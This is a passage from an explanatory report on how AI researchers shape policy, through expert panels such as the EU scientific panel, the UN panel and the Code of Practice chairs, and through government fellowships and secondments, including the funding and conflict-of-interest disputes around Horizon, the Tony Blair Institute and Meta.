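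Other events also contributed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which made Congress less likely to override a California statute soon. Evidence of danger had also grown. The final report cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Bommasani and colleagues added several paragraphs on such risks after publishing their draft.

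A lighter bill with less industry opposition might well have passed without any working group. But Newsom had publicly said that regulation must rest on evidence, and would have found it awkward to sign a successor to SB 1047 without any evidence behind it. The report gave him a respectable reason to sign, and gave Wiener language that Newsom would find hard to reject. This use of research was partly symbolic, since Newsom may have wanted a lighter bill all along. The review criteria and the public's right to report incidents look more like real effects of the report on the bill's content.

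Wiener's office could help settle the question by releasing its drafts from May and June 2025. If the yearly review and the public reporting channel first appeared after 17 June, the case for the report's influence would be stronger.

### An EU panel with a formal alarm

Bommasani and colleagues cited the EU's AI Act as one way to deal with outdated thresholds. Under the Act, a scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model that falls below the usual threshold of 10^25 operations. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

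The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedures. Suppose a company releases a model trained with half that amount of computation, and panel members suspect that it is unusually good at attacking power grids. If they need the company's own test results, 20 of the 60 members can authorise a colleague to ask the AI Office to obtain them. The office can refuse, but must give its reasons. The panel can then send the office a "qualified alert" if at least 31 members vote for it. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or classify it as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the company.

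The panel can therefore force the office to look at a danger, which few advisory bodies can do, but it can't force the office to act. The regulation lets the AI Office close an alert and doesn't say that the office must give reasons, although its rule on requests for information does. The office and the Commission's research centre supply the panel's secretariat, so the experts depend on staff from the body they advise. Members receive pay only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so anyone who starts work on an alert unprompted would apparently do it unpaid.

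The independence rules bar members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their judgement, and they require the Commission to publish every member's declaration of interests. The wording is less clear about a member whose employer, such as a nonprofit that tests models, has a contract with a developer.

The panel was slow to set up. The Commission adopted the rules in March 2025 and took applications from June to September. It named the members on 1 June 2026, only two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The office may need the help, since its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

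At least four-fifths of the panel's 60 members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Eleven are nationals of other countries, one fewer than the maximum. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the panel. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models and about AI systems that improve themselves. The panel first met in person on 23 November. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions the special meeting but no alert.

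### Thirteen chairs write a code

The EU had a different group of experts write rules. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to assess serious risks, respect copyright and document their models, but leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply.

In September 2024 the EU's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI. They published three drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and national governments commented during the process. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, and the Commission judged it adequate on 1 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

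The chairs had more influence over the code's details than a panel that only gives advice. Once the Commission accepted their text, a signatory had to follow it or explain to the AI Office how else it was obeying the law. But the chairs could not go beyond the AI Act, and companies could reject the code and prove compliance another way, so a chair who asked for too much would have risked losing signatures.

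### Panels that only assess evidence

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a narrower task. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. Unlike the EU panel, the UN panel includes people from the private sector. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

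The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published in July, describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel can document what scientists agree and disagree about, but can't tell governments what to do. In a personal message published alongside the report, the co-chairs could go somewhat further without needing the other 38 members to agree. They expressed deep concern about the race for competitive advantage in AI, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

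The International AI Safety Report follows a similar model but began outside the UN. The UK government commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and chose Bengio as chair. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 96 experts took part, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The second edition, in February 2026, had over 100 contributors. Both editions summarise evidence and recommend no policies.

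A report without recommendations can still influence legislation. The Californian working group based its account of AI's risks directly on the first edition. It listed hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the dangers for which evidence was growing. SB 53's findings list the same three dangers, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers them all. SB 1047 had already covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so the report probably helped legislators justify a concern that many of them already had.

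| | EU scientific panel | Code of Practice chairs | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | European Commission, after an open call | EU AI Office, from applicants | UN General Assembly, after an open call | UK government chose the chair; governments nominate the advisory panel |
| Members | 60 | 13 | 40 | 96 for the first edition, over 100 for the second |
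| Mandate | Advise the AI Office and warn of risks | Draft a code that companies can sign | Assess evidence without prescribing policy | Summarise evidence without recommending policy |
| Publication | Opinions, unless confidential | Three drafts and a final text | Reports and thematic briefs | Full reports and shorter updates |
| Duty to respond | AI Office must process an alert within two weeks | Commission had to assess the code | None | None |
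| Independence | No job or compromising contract with an AI provider; public declarations | Independence a condition of selection | Members serve in a personal capacity | Writers, not governments, control the text |
| Staff | AI Office and Commission research centre | AI Office, with contractors | UN Secretariat | Secretariat at the UK's AISI |
| Term | Two years, renewable | September 2024 to July 2025 | February 2026 to February 2029 | One edition at a time |
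| Output by December 2026 | Regular and special meetings | Final code, July 2025 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |

These bodies draw on a small pool of people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel, was one of the Code of Practice chairs and reviewed the Californian draft. Four of the 13 people who drafted the code now sit on the EU panel, which advises on how to enforce the rules underlying the code. People who serve on several bodies bring experience from one to the next, but if all five bodies warn about the same danger, an official shouldn't count that as five independent opinions.

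### Researchers in office

Governments can also hire researchers. Jade Leung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at OpenAI before joining the UK's AISI, and became its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would leave both full-time roles at the end of the month for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists Leung's new posts as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Leung would also take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

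Unlike a panel that meets every few months, an adviser in the Prime Minister's office can comment on a policy while officials are still drafting it and learn within a day why the Treasury objects. But the public sees very little of the adviser's work. The AI minister credited Leung with building up AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, the areas where Britain wants to attract data centres. Outsiders can't tell what Leung advised on any of these or which advice ministers rejected.

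The roles can also conflict. Leung helped to run an institute that tests companies' models for dangers while advising a government that wanted those companies to invest. Someone in that position may be able to reconcile the two aims better than anyone else, but can't easily criticise the result in public. Much also depends on one person, and the government had not yet named a successor when Leung stepped back.

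### Metzinger's missing red lines

The most serious criticism of expert panels is that they lend respectability to what governments or companies already wanted to do. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this criticism as one of the 52 members of an expert group on AI that the European Commission set up in 2018.

The group spent nine months writing ethics guidelines. Metzinger worked on a list of "red lines", including bans on autonomous weapons and on the scoring of citizens by the state. In Metzinger's account, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, first asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published version used the phrase "critical concerns". In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly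 industry-dominated".

Metzinger later accused companies of "ethics washing", which Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) describes as funding ethical debate to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation. Haggstrom shared Metzinger's disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), but had helped him with some of the unsuccessful drafting, so his assessment isn't independent.

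Even Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, though also a compromise "of which I am not proud", in a newspaper article extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Part of the problem was the group's mandate. As AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* notes, the Commission had also asked the group for advice on making Europe's AI industry more competitive. That gave the Commission good reason to invite companies.

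The Commission presented the guidelines as a first step and asked organisations to test them. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, which cover conflicts of interest, because it said they contained personal data. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group with a seat among the experts, said his organisation had criticised the industry's dominance and pushed for red lines. Access Now received some funding from technology companies.

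Later events support only part of Metzinger's charge. In February 2020 the Commission's plans for AI policy again disappointed many of the group's members, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. But the guidelines did not prevent regulation, even if companies hoped they would. The AI Act of 2024 bans several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, though it exempts military uses and so leaves out Metzinger's red line on autonomous weapons.

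The Commission has since separated experts from interest groups. Company employees can't join the scientific panel, whose members' declarations are public. Businesses and campaigners sit on a separate Advisory Forum. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the forum has one co-chair for commercial views and another for non-commercial ones. These rules address the main complaints about the 2018 group, although the Commission still chooses the members of the scientific panel.

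### Who got into the workshops

The drafting of the Code of Practice drew similar complaints. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that model providers had attended special workshops with the chairs, while most civil society groups had to rely on large online meetings and written comments. They argued that this access had helped companies weaken the text. For example, the third draft had moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose whether to assess.

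The AI Office had announced the workshops in advance, explained that providers were the code's main addressees because they would have to follow it, and promised to share minutes with the other participants. This reasonably answers the charge of secrecy. Chairs who have never managed a large training run also need to hear from people who have, or they may demand a test that nobody can perform. But neither point answers the complaint about unequal influence, because reading the minutes is a poor substitute for being able to object during the meeting.

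The result was mixed for the companies. The final code requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk every time: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list omits discrimination, as the campaigners had feared it would. But the code asks for outside evaluation of the riskiest models in many cases, which SB 53 doesn't, and Meta disliked the text enough not to sign it.

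A researcher could test the campaigners' claim more directly, because the chairs published every draft. The researcher would list the changes that companies and civil society groups requested after each version, then count how many appeared in the next. Companies might have more requests adopted simply because they can spot technical mistakes that the chairs are glad to correct, so the count should separate corrections, such as fixing a wrong definition of computing power, from changes that reduce what a company has to do.

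## How do secondments and fellowships work, and who pays for them?

A researcher on a secondment or policy fellowship works inside a government office, whereas members of advisory panels usually keep their own jobs and meet officials every few weeks or months. A university, charity or company often pays some or all of the researcher's salary, which makes the placements cheap for governments but has also caused much of the controversy about them.

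A secondee has an employer to go back to, while many fellows leave their old job and look for a new one afterwards. But some fellowships, including the main British scheme for academics, are secondments awarded by competition.

### From application to first day

The Horizon Fellowship places experts on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Washington offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began in 2022, runs it. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the timetable for people who applied by 30 August 2026:

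1. Selection, autumn 2026. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references.
2. Training, January to March 2027. Fellows study part-time, mostly online, while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo.
3. Matching, April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers, and nearly all find a place.
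4. Placement, from about summer 2027. Horizon pays the salary and the host office directs all the work.

Most placements last a year, with a possible second. Junior fellows get six months and can work only in think tanks.

In 2026 Horizon also advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for agencies that can't wait until the next summer for an AI expert. It sought people with enough experience to be useful in an executive branch office from their first day. The call, reproduced in Ogar (2026), *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, closed on 22 July and promised placements as soon as possible.

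Pay has to be high enough to attract people whom AI companies also want. Horizon's 2027 fellowship has a base salary of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. But in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, warned against paying so much that a programme attracts people who would refuse an ordinary government salary afterwards. At the time, most fellows earned $105,000. Rapid response fellows start at $170,000 and senior ones at $250,000. The higher pay makes sense if Horizon wants them for an urgent job and cares less about starting them on a career.

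Security requirements vary by office. The Federation of American Scientists tells applicants for its Impact Fellowship that fellows usually go through background screening but don't receive a security clearance, the formal permission to see classified information. Horizon prefers rapid response candidates who already have a clearance, because several host offices require it. Clearance matters more in AI policy now that Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test to determine which models it covers. A fellow without clearance could help draft a department's public guidance on AI but couldn't read that test.

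### Borrowing a professor for two years

US federal agencies can borrow researchers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The agency and the researcher's employer sign a written agreement, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, doesn't have to approve. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* sets out the terms:

- The employer must be a university, a state, local or tribal government, a federally funded research centre or a nonprofit that an agency has certified. An ordinary AI company doesn't qualify. The researcher must have held a career job there for at least 90 days.
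- The agency may pay all, some or none of the costs.
- The researcher may lead a project and assign work, but can't rate, reward or discipline federal employees.
- An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more.
- The agreement should guarantee the researcher's old job or a comparable one afterwards. Either side can end the assignment early, and it must end if the researcher loses the job at home.

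*Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, covers four agencies chosen because they might use the act often: the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Even these agencies rarely used it. In the five fiscal years to 2020, the parts of the agencies that had data took in 519 people and sent out 41. Those taken in made up less than 1% of the agencies' civilian workforce in any year. Officials said that few offices knew about the act and that they couldn't spare their own staff for years at a time.

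Some of the work was technical and important. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the act to bring in a manager for its AI programmes, and its officials credited one of the projects with major advances in voice recognition.

The agencies mostly found people through existing collaborations, without advertising. This is much faster than Horizon's process, but a researcher whom nobody in the agency knows is unlikely to hear about the post.

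GAO also examined 53 agreements to see who paid. The agencies usually reimbursed the employer for all or most of the researcher's salary, benefits and travel. The Energy Department aimed to have employers cover at least 15% of salary and benefits. It succeeded in seven of the nine cases in the sample and saved about $33,000 on each. NASA tried a similar rule in 2008 but dropped it in 2010 because most of its partner universities had no way to fund their share. An agency that insists on a contribution may therefore get more people from rich organisations, which are also the most likely to have a policy agenda.

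Much of the conflict-of-interest law for federal employees also applies to researchers on loan to the government. They can't take part in matters in which they, their family or their employer has a financial interest. After they leave, they can't lobby the government about particular cases they worked on, such as a contract with a named company. Energy Department officials said that some candidates had turned down posts because of such limits. Where relevant, the agreements usually also restricted how researchers could use the data and research from the assignment, so anyone who hopes to publish has good reason to settle this before signing.

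The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had no complete or accurate count of assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. OPM's records therefore couldn't have shown how many AI researchers were working in federal agencies under the act, or who was paying them. GAO recommended that OPM get a complete and accurate count, but OPM disagreed.

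### Fellows in Congress

Congressional offices take fellows under the ethics rules of the House and Senate. TechCongress, a programme that recruits engineers and other technologists, had placed 130 fellows on Capitol Hill by 2025, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. Thirty had become full-time congressional staff, and five more did so that year. One of the five became Senator Cynthia Lummis's adviser on AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Another joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on technology exports.

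The 35 are about 27% of the 130. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because TechCongress counts only jobs in Congress, while Horizon also counts jobs elsewhere in government and in policy.

Neither figure shows how many of these people would have found similar jobs without a fellowship. Those who apply already want to work in policy, and the programmes pick the most promising. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found that all the fellows interviewed thought Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But it judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed selection would be more convincing. There should be enough of these applicants, since the Federation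 of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that 3,700 people applied for a single AI safety fellowship.

A fellow in Congress also works for a politician with positions to defend. If the senator opposes licences for AI developers, the fellow may spend a week improving the case against them. In Pielke's terms, the fellow has become an advocate for a policy that somebody else chose. This fits Akerlof and colleagues' finding that Congress uses science mostly to support positions members already hold. Committee jobs may leave a little more room for open questions, but committee staff also work for a politician, either the chair or the senior member of the other party.

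### Britain's 111 policy fellows

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, has a fellowship scheme that seconds academics to government. One of its councils ran a pilot in 2021. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton (2024), in *Stepping Out*, report that the pilot drew 96 applications and placed 24 fellows from 20 universities with ten government hosts. A second round in 2023 offered 49 placements at 26 hosts and drew 153 applications. The Institute for Government puts the total at 111 fellowships, including a third round in 2025.

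The pilot fellowships lasted up to 18 months. For the first three months, fellows spent one day a week planning the work with their host. They then worked in the department at least three days a week for six to twelve months, and spent one day a week for up to three more months passing on what they had learned. A fellow who worked in the department three days a week for a year was therefore there for the equivalent of about seven months full-time, and spent some of that time waiting for a laptop, an email address and access to data.

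Publishing caused tension because universities reward publications, while departments worry about confidentiality and data security. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton recommended that fellows and hosts agree on clearer expectations about what fellows could publish.

A few departments also run their own schemes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for AI policy, set up a 12-month part-time fellowship for experienced researchers. It found candidates through learned societies such as the Royal Society and bodies such as techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Each placement began with a written description of a problem for the fellow and officials to work on together, and a central team handled training and administration.

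The Institute for Government recommends this model to other departments. But even a well-run scheme can lose its host department. The government abolished DSIT in its 2026 reorganisation, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* notes.

### Why placements fail

People involved in British secondments gave the Institute for Government five reasons why some go wrong: staff turnover in the host team, poor induction, no jointly agreed work plan, nobody with time to manage the secondee, and mismatched expectations. These problems were more common in one-off placements than in organised schemes, though many one-off placements succeed.

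These problems tend to make each other worse. Suppose a department borrows a specialist in testing AI models, and the official who asked for her leaves in the second month. Her new manager wanted someone to draft a consultation, and there is no work plan recording what the department agreed. Nobody has explained how advice reaches the minister, so the specialist writes a 40-page report on testing methods that nobody reads.

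The CAPE project, the large English programme that Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver evaluated, identified six conditions for a good placement:

- The host prepares for the secondee and makes everyone's responsibilities clear.
- The secondee is a real member of the team.
- The two sides design the work together, with room for experiments and for the secondee to challenge the team.
- The project can change if the department's needs do.
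- Each side understands how the other works.
- The university and the department pass on what they learn to their wider communities.

Most of these conditions cost little. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton also suggest giving each fellow two contacts in the department, so that one resignation doesn't leave the fellow without one. In the invented example, a second contact and a one-page work plan might have saved the placement.

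### What participants can and can't tell evaluators

Flinders and Benson-Egglenton conclude that the 2021 scheme was very successful and exceeded its original ambitions. No fellow dropped out, and all 18 they interviewed had enjoyed it and learned a lot about how research and policy interact. Host staff were also positive.

But only 11 host staff took part, and ten of the people originally invited were on long-term leave or had left their posts. The evaluation therefore probably missed some of the placements that staff turnover damaged most. Two earlier online surveys each got replies from only two hosts.

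*Stepping Up* (Morris and Tofts, 2025) covers the 2023 round and is based mainly on focus groups and interviews. Morris and Tofts also judged the scheme a success, but found that academics often arrived expecting to produce journal articles while departments expected immediate analysis. Slow administration took up part of the placement, and the 2024 general election changed priorities. Fellows and hosts consistently said that 18 months was too short, and Morris and Tofts recommend two years.

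They also found that the schemes mostly changed people's skills, relationships and thinking, and seldom changed policy directly. This is close to what Weiss called enlightenment, and it makes the schemes hard to judge. Fellows can reliably report that the induction was poor or that a colleague started asking better questions, but they are much less reliable on whether a policy would have been different without the fellowship, especially if their careers depend partly on saying that it would.

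The evaluators are not fully independent either. Both teams wrote their reports for UKRI, which funds the scheme. Tofts coordinates policy fellowships at University College London and co-wrote the CAPE guidance with the six conditions. That background is useful, but it means the 2023 evaluation doesn't independently confirm the guidance.

Researchers could get better evidence of fellows' effect, without a large trial, by comparing offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Most fellows receive more than one offer, so there are offices in the second group every year. The comparison could count each office's AI hearings, bills, amendments and technical staff over the following two years. It should also adjust for each office's earlier activity on AI, since fellows may choose the offices that are already most active. Even so, it would be more informative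 than asking fellows whether they made a difference.

### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

The best-known funding dispute began in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. The fellows worked in places such as the Defense Department, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

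Open Philanthropy had long worried that future AI could threaten human survival. Critics told Bordelon that its network was drawing attention away from present harms, including some that leading AI companies would rather not discuss. Open Philanthropy had also committed $30 million to one of those companies, OpenAI, in 2017.

Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article for Fortune, wrote that the organisation was wielding its influence covertly. This slightly overstates the secrecy, since Bordelon had found some of the placements on Horizon's own website. But someone who knew that a Senate aide was a Horizon fellow might not have known who funded Horizon.

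Zwetsloot defended the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He said that he had run it independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon also refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes.

The dispute resurfaced after Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed out that many people in effective altruism, a movement Moskovitz belongs to, support limits on chip exports to China. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a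 conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

The article shows that a fellow had an opportunity to influence the bill, but not that the fellow did. Banks's office didn't reply when asked. Many Republicans with no connection to Horizon also want tighter controls on exports to China. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of export controls. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

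Horizon's defence answers the claim that a donor tells fellows what to do, but a donor can have an effect just by paying for experts on one subject. A Senate office that gets a free AI specialist but no free housing specialist will probably do more on AI. Horizon also says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, but people who worry about AI may be more likely to apply. An anonymous survey of all applicants' views, before selection, could show whether the fellows differ from the other applicants.

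American law doesn't deal with this well. The main conflict-of-interest statute concerns financial interests, and a foundation that wants stricter AI rules because it fears a catastrophe may not profit from them. Horizon also doesn't fit well under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which the Washington Examiner says it uses. (The newspaper says the act also covers Congress, but OPM's guidance refers only to federal agencies.) OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on these assignments because the act isn't meant for changing careers, which is largely what Horizon exists to help people do.

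### Tony Blair's institute in the technology department

In Britain, the criticism has concerned organisations closer to industry. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), an article on the news site openDemocracy, described three placements in DSIT.

The civil servant in the title is Laura Gilbert, who had led a technical AI team in government. Shone reports that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, hired Gilbert and sent her straight back to her old job. Gilbert told openDemocracy that she was seconded from the Ellison Institute of Technology, which the Oracle founder Larry Ellison set up. She said she returned to hand over to an interim replacement while her team moved into DSIT. She left after four months and became the TBI's head of AI.

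Gilbert's explanation is plausible, because moving a team between departments is difficult without the person who built it. But she could have done the same handover by staying on the public payroll for four more months. The arrangement also weakened the rules on officials who leave. When a DSIT official joined the TBI, the UK government banned them from using government contacts to influence policy for the institute, though it still allowed contact on matters "aligned with government policy". A former official who returns on secondment does not need to lobby her old colleagues, because she works alongside them.

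The TBI also paid its senior policy adviser Tom Westgarth to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. Shone writes that Westgarth claimed on LinkedIn to have played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI strategy, but the wording openDemocracy quotes is that he advised "on delivering" the plan. The government published the plan in January 2025, about two months after he arrived, so he had much more time to influence how departments carried it out than what it contained.

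The remaining placement came from Faculty, a company that sells AI software and consulting. It sent an employee to DSIT for four months from October 2024. Earlier that year, it had lent someone for one day a week over two months to Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election. Labour valued that help at £36,000, or roughly £600 an hour, which may reflect Faculty's client rates more than its staff's pay.

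Faculty later won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. They came from the education and housing departments, not DSIT, and openDemocracy doesn't show that the secondment helped Faculty win them. This is harder to judge because the government declined to explain what the secondee did.

A government spokesperson made "no apologies" for bringing in experts from universities and industry, and said that the usual ethics rules applied to every secondee. The TBI pointed out that Westgarth had announced his secondment publicly. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, said that staff from the TBI and the Ellison Institute shouldn't help write technology policy. Excluding them would remove the conflict of interest, but the government would lose some people who know how AI systems work. A university researcher may have no contracts to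 win but lack experience running large software projects.

### Meta's gift

Companies can also fund placements without sending their own staff. In 2025, Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, for an Open-Source AI Fellowship. Fellows spend a year in government building AI tools with openly available code. DSIT's secondments team supported the scheme, according to the Institute for Government.

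The government argued in its defence that public bodies could run and adapt such tools themselves, without depending on a supplier of closed software. This is a real benefit. Anyone can also inspect open code for signs that it favours the donor, whereas a secondee's private advice to a minister leaves no comparable record to check.

Meta still benefits if officials come to see open models as normal and safe, because it has released powerful models, called Llama, that anyone can download. If a fellow builds a useful tool on one of these models, the department has a reason to oppose rules that would restrict the model, even if no one at Meta asks it to.

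As in Horizon's case, an intermediary chooses the fellows and the host department directs their work, so the donor has no direct control over them. But AI rules would bind Meta, so if grants from a foundation with strong views on AI need scrutiny, grants from a developer like Meta need more.

### What the Foreign Office asks of its fellows

Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) has the most detailed published safeguards for such placements of any scheme discussed here. Its *Conflict of Interest and Publication Guidance for Research and Policy Fellows* (April 2024) has 22 clauses. The guidance covers academics and others who keep links to their home institution, and is meant to protect that institution as well as the government.

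Under clauses 3 to 6, fellows must enter their interests in a register when they start and review them with their manager every six months. They have to list investments, outside jobs, unpaid roles and any money their university receives or seeks from the FCDO. They must also declare organisations with which they have a substantive "financial or intellectual affiliation", a broader requirement than the American law's, which focuses on money. When a conflict might arise in a discussion, they have to mention it themselves and not assume that others know.

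Under clauses 7 and 17, fellows advise on their subject but generally don't write policy directly or decide who gets funding, and they can't have authority over money.

Clauses 8 to 14 are meant to stop a university gaining an advantage in grant competitions. Suppose a fellow helps to design a programme on AI in developing countries. She can't tell her university about it before other bidders know, join a bid during her secondment or judge any bid her university makes. Afterwards, if she had a significant part in designing the programme, she needs the chief scientific adviser's agreement to lead a bid for it.

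Clauses 18 to 22 let fellows keep publishing but require them to show drafts to the chief scientific adviser or a deputy. Fellows can refuse changes unless the draft reveals secret, confidential or personal information or could affect relations with other countries. This protects researchers fairly well, but clause 18 also forbids disclosing political information that could "embarrass" the government. A fellow who learned that ministers had ignored a worrying safety test result might be unable to write about it.

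In exceptionally serious cases, breaking the rules can end the secondment and bar the university from FCDO funding, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff.

### Which safeguards fit which case?

In 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor in technology companies, became chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI. To deal with the conflict of interest, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building large general-purpose models or tools to make those models safe. Selling shares removes the financial interest, whereas declaring them only discloses it, but selling can't address a conflict that comes from an employer's investments.

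The FCDO guidance applies only to the FCDO's own fellows, so the table shows what similar rules could have done in the three disputes.

| Safeguard | Horizon fellows | TBI, Ellison Institute and Faculty | Meta-funded fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare financial and intellectual ties | Partly: shows the link to Horizon, perhaps not to its donors | Yes, though only inside the department unless it publishes the register | Partly: shows the link to the Turing Institute, perhaps not to Meta |
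| Don't write policy or control money | Would rule out much of the work in Congress | Yes, especially for Westgarth | Little effect, since fellows build software |
| Limits on bids and on sharing inside information | Little effect, since Horizon isn't competing for contracts | Yes, especially for Faculty | Little effect unless Meta bids for related work |
| Right to publish after review | Protects fellows' candour, not the public from a conflict | Same | Same |
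| Sell personal investments, as Hogarth did | Only for fellows who own shares in AI companies | Only for personal shares, not the employer's interests | Only for fellows who own shares in Meta or its rivals |

The FCDO's rules would have helped most with Faculty, because they are designed for employers who want government money. They fit Horizon and the Meta fellowship less well, because any influence there would come from a donor rather than the employer. A public register could fill much of this gap by listing each placement's fellow, host team, employer, ultimate funder and task. Some of this is already public, as in Westgarth's LinkedIn announcement, but readers shouldn't have to search social media for it.

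Governments could also pay the salaries. This would remove the donor's influence over which posts exist, though not the secondee's loyalty to an employer. The sums are small by government standards. Paying 20 Horizon fellows $130,000 each would cost $2.6 million a year before benefits. But legislatures would have to approve the money, and a new government could cut it. Alternatively, several donors could pay into a common fund without choosing each placement's subject or office.

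Some conflicts may be too large for any of these measures. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, objected that Matt Clifford was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. The usual remedy is recusal, or staying out of decisions that affect the other employer. Onwurah asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant for recusal and require someone to change roles. Recusal may be enough for a fellow who works on one narrow problem, but if half the agency's decisions affect AI companies, a chair who stays out of them can't do much of the job.

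## Do public consultations carry research into decisions?

Researchers who can't get a meeting, a seat on a panel or a fellowship can still answer a public consultation without an invitation. In the United States, the law sometimes requires the agency to reply. But agencies are much more likely to reply than to change their plans.

### Open questions and draft rules

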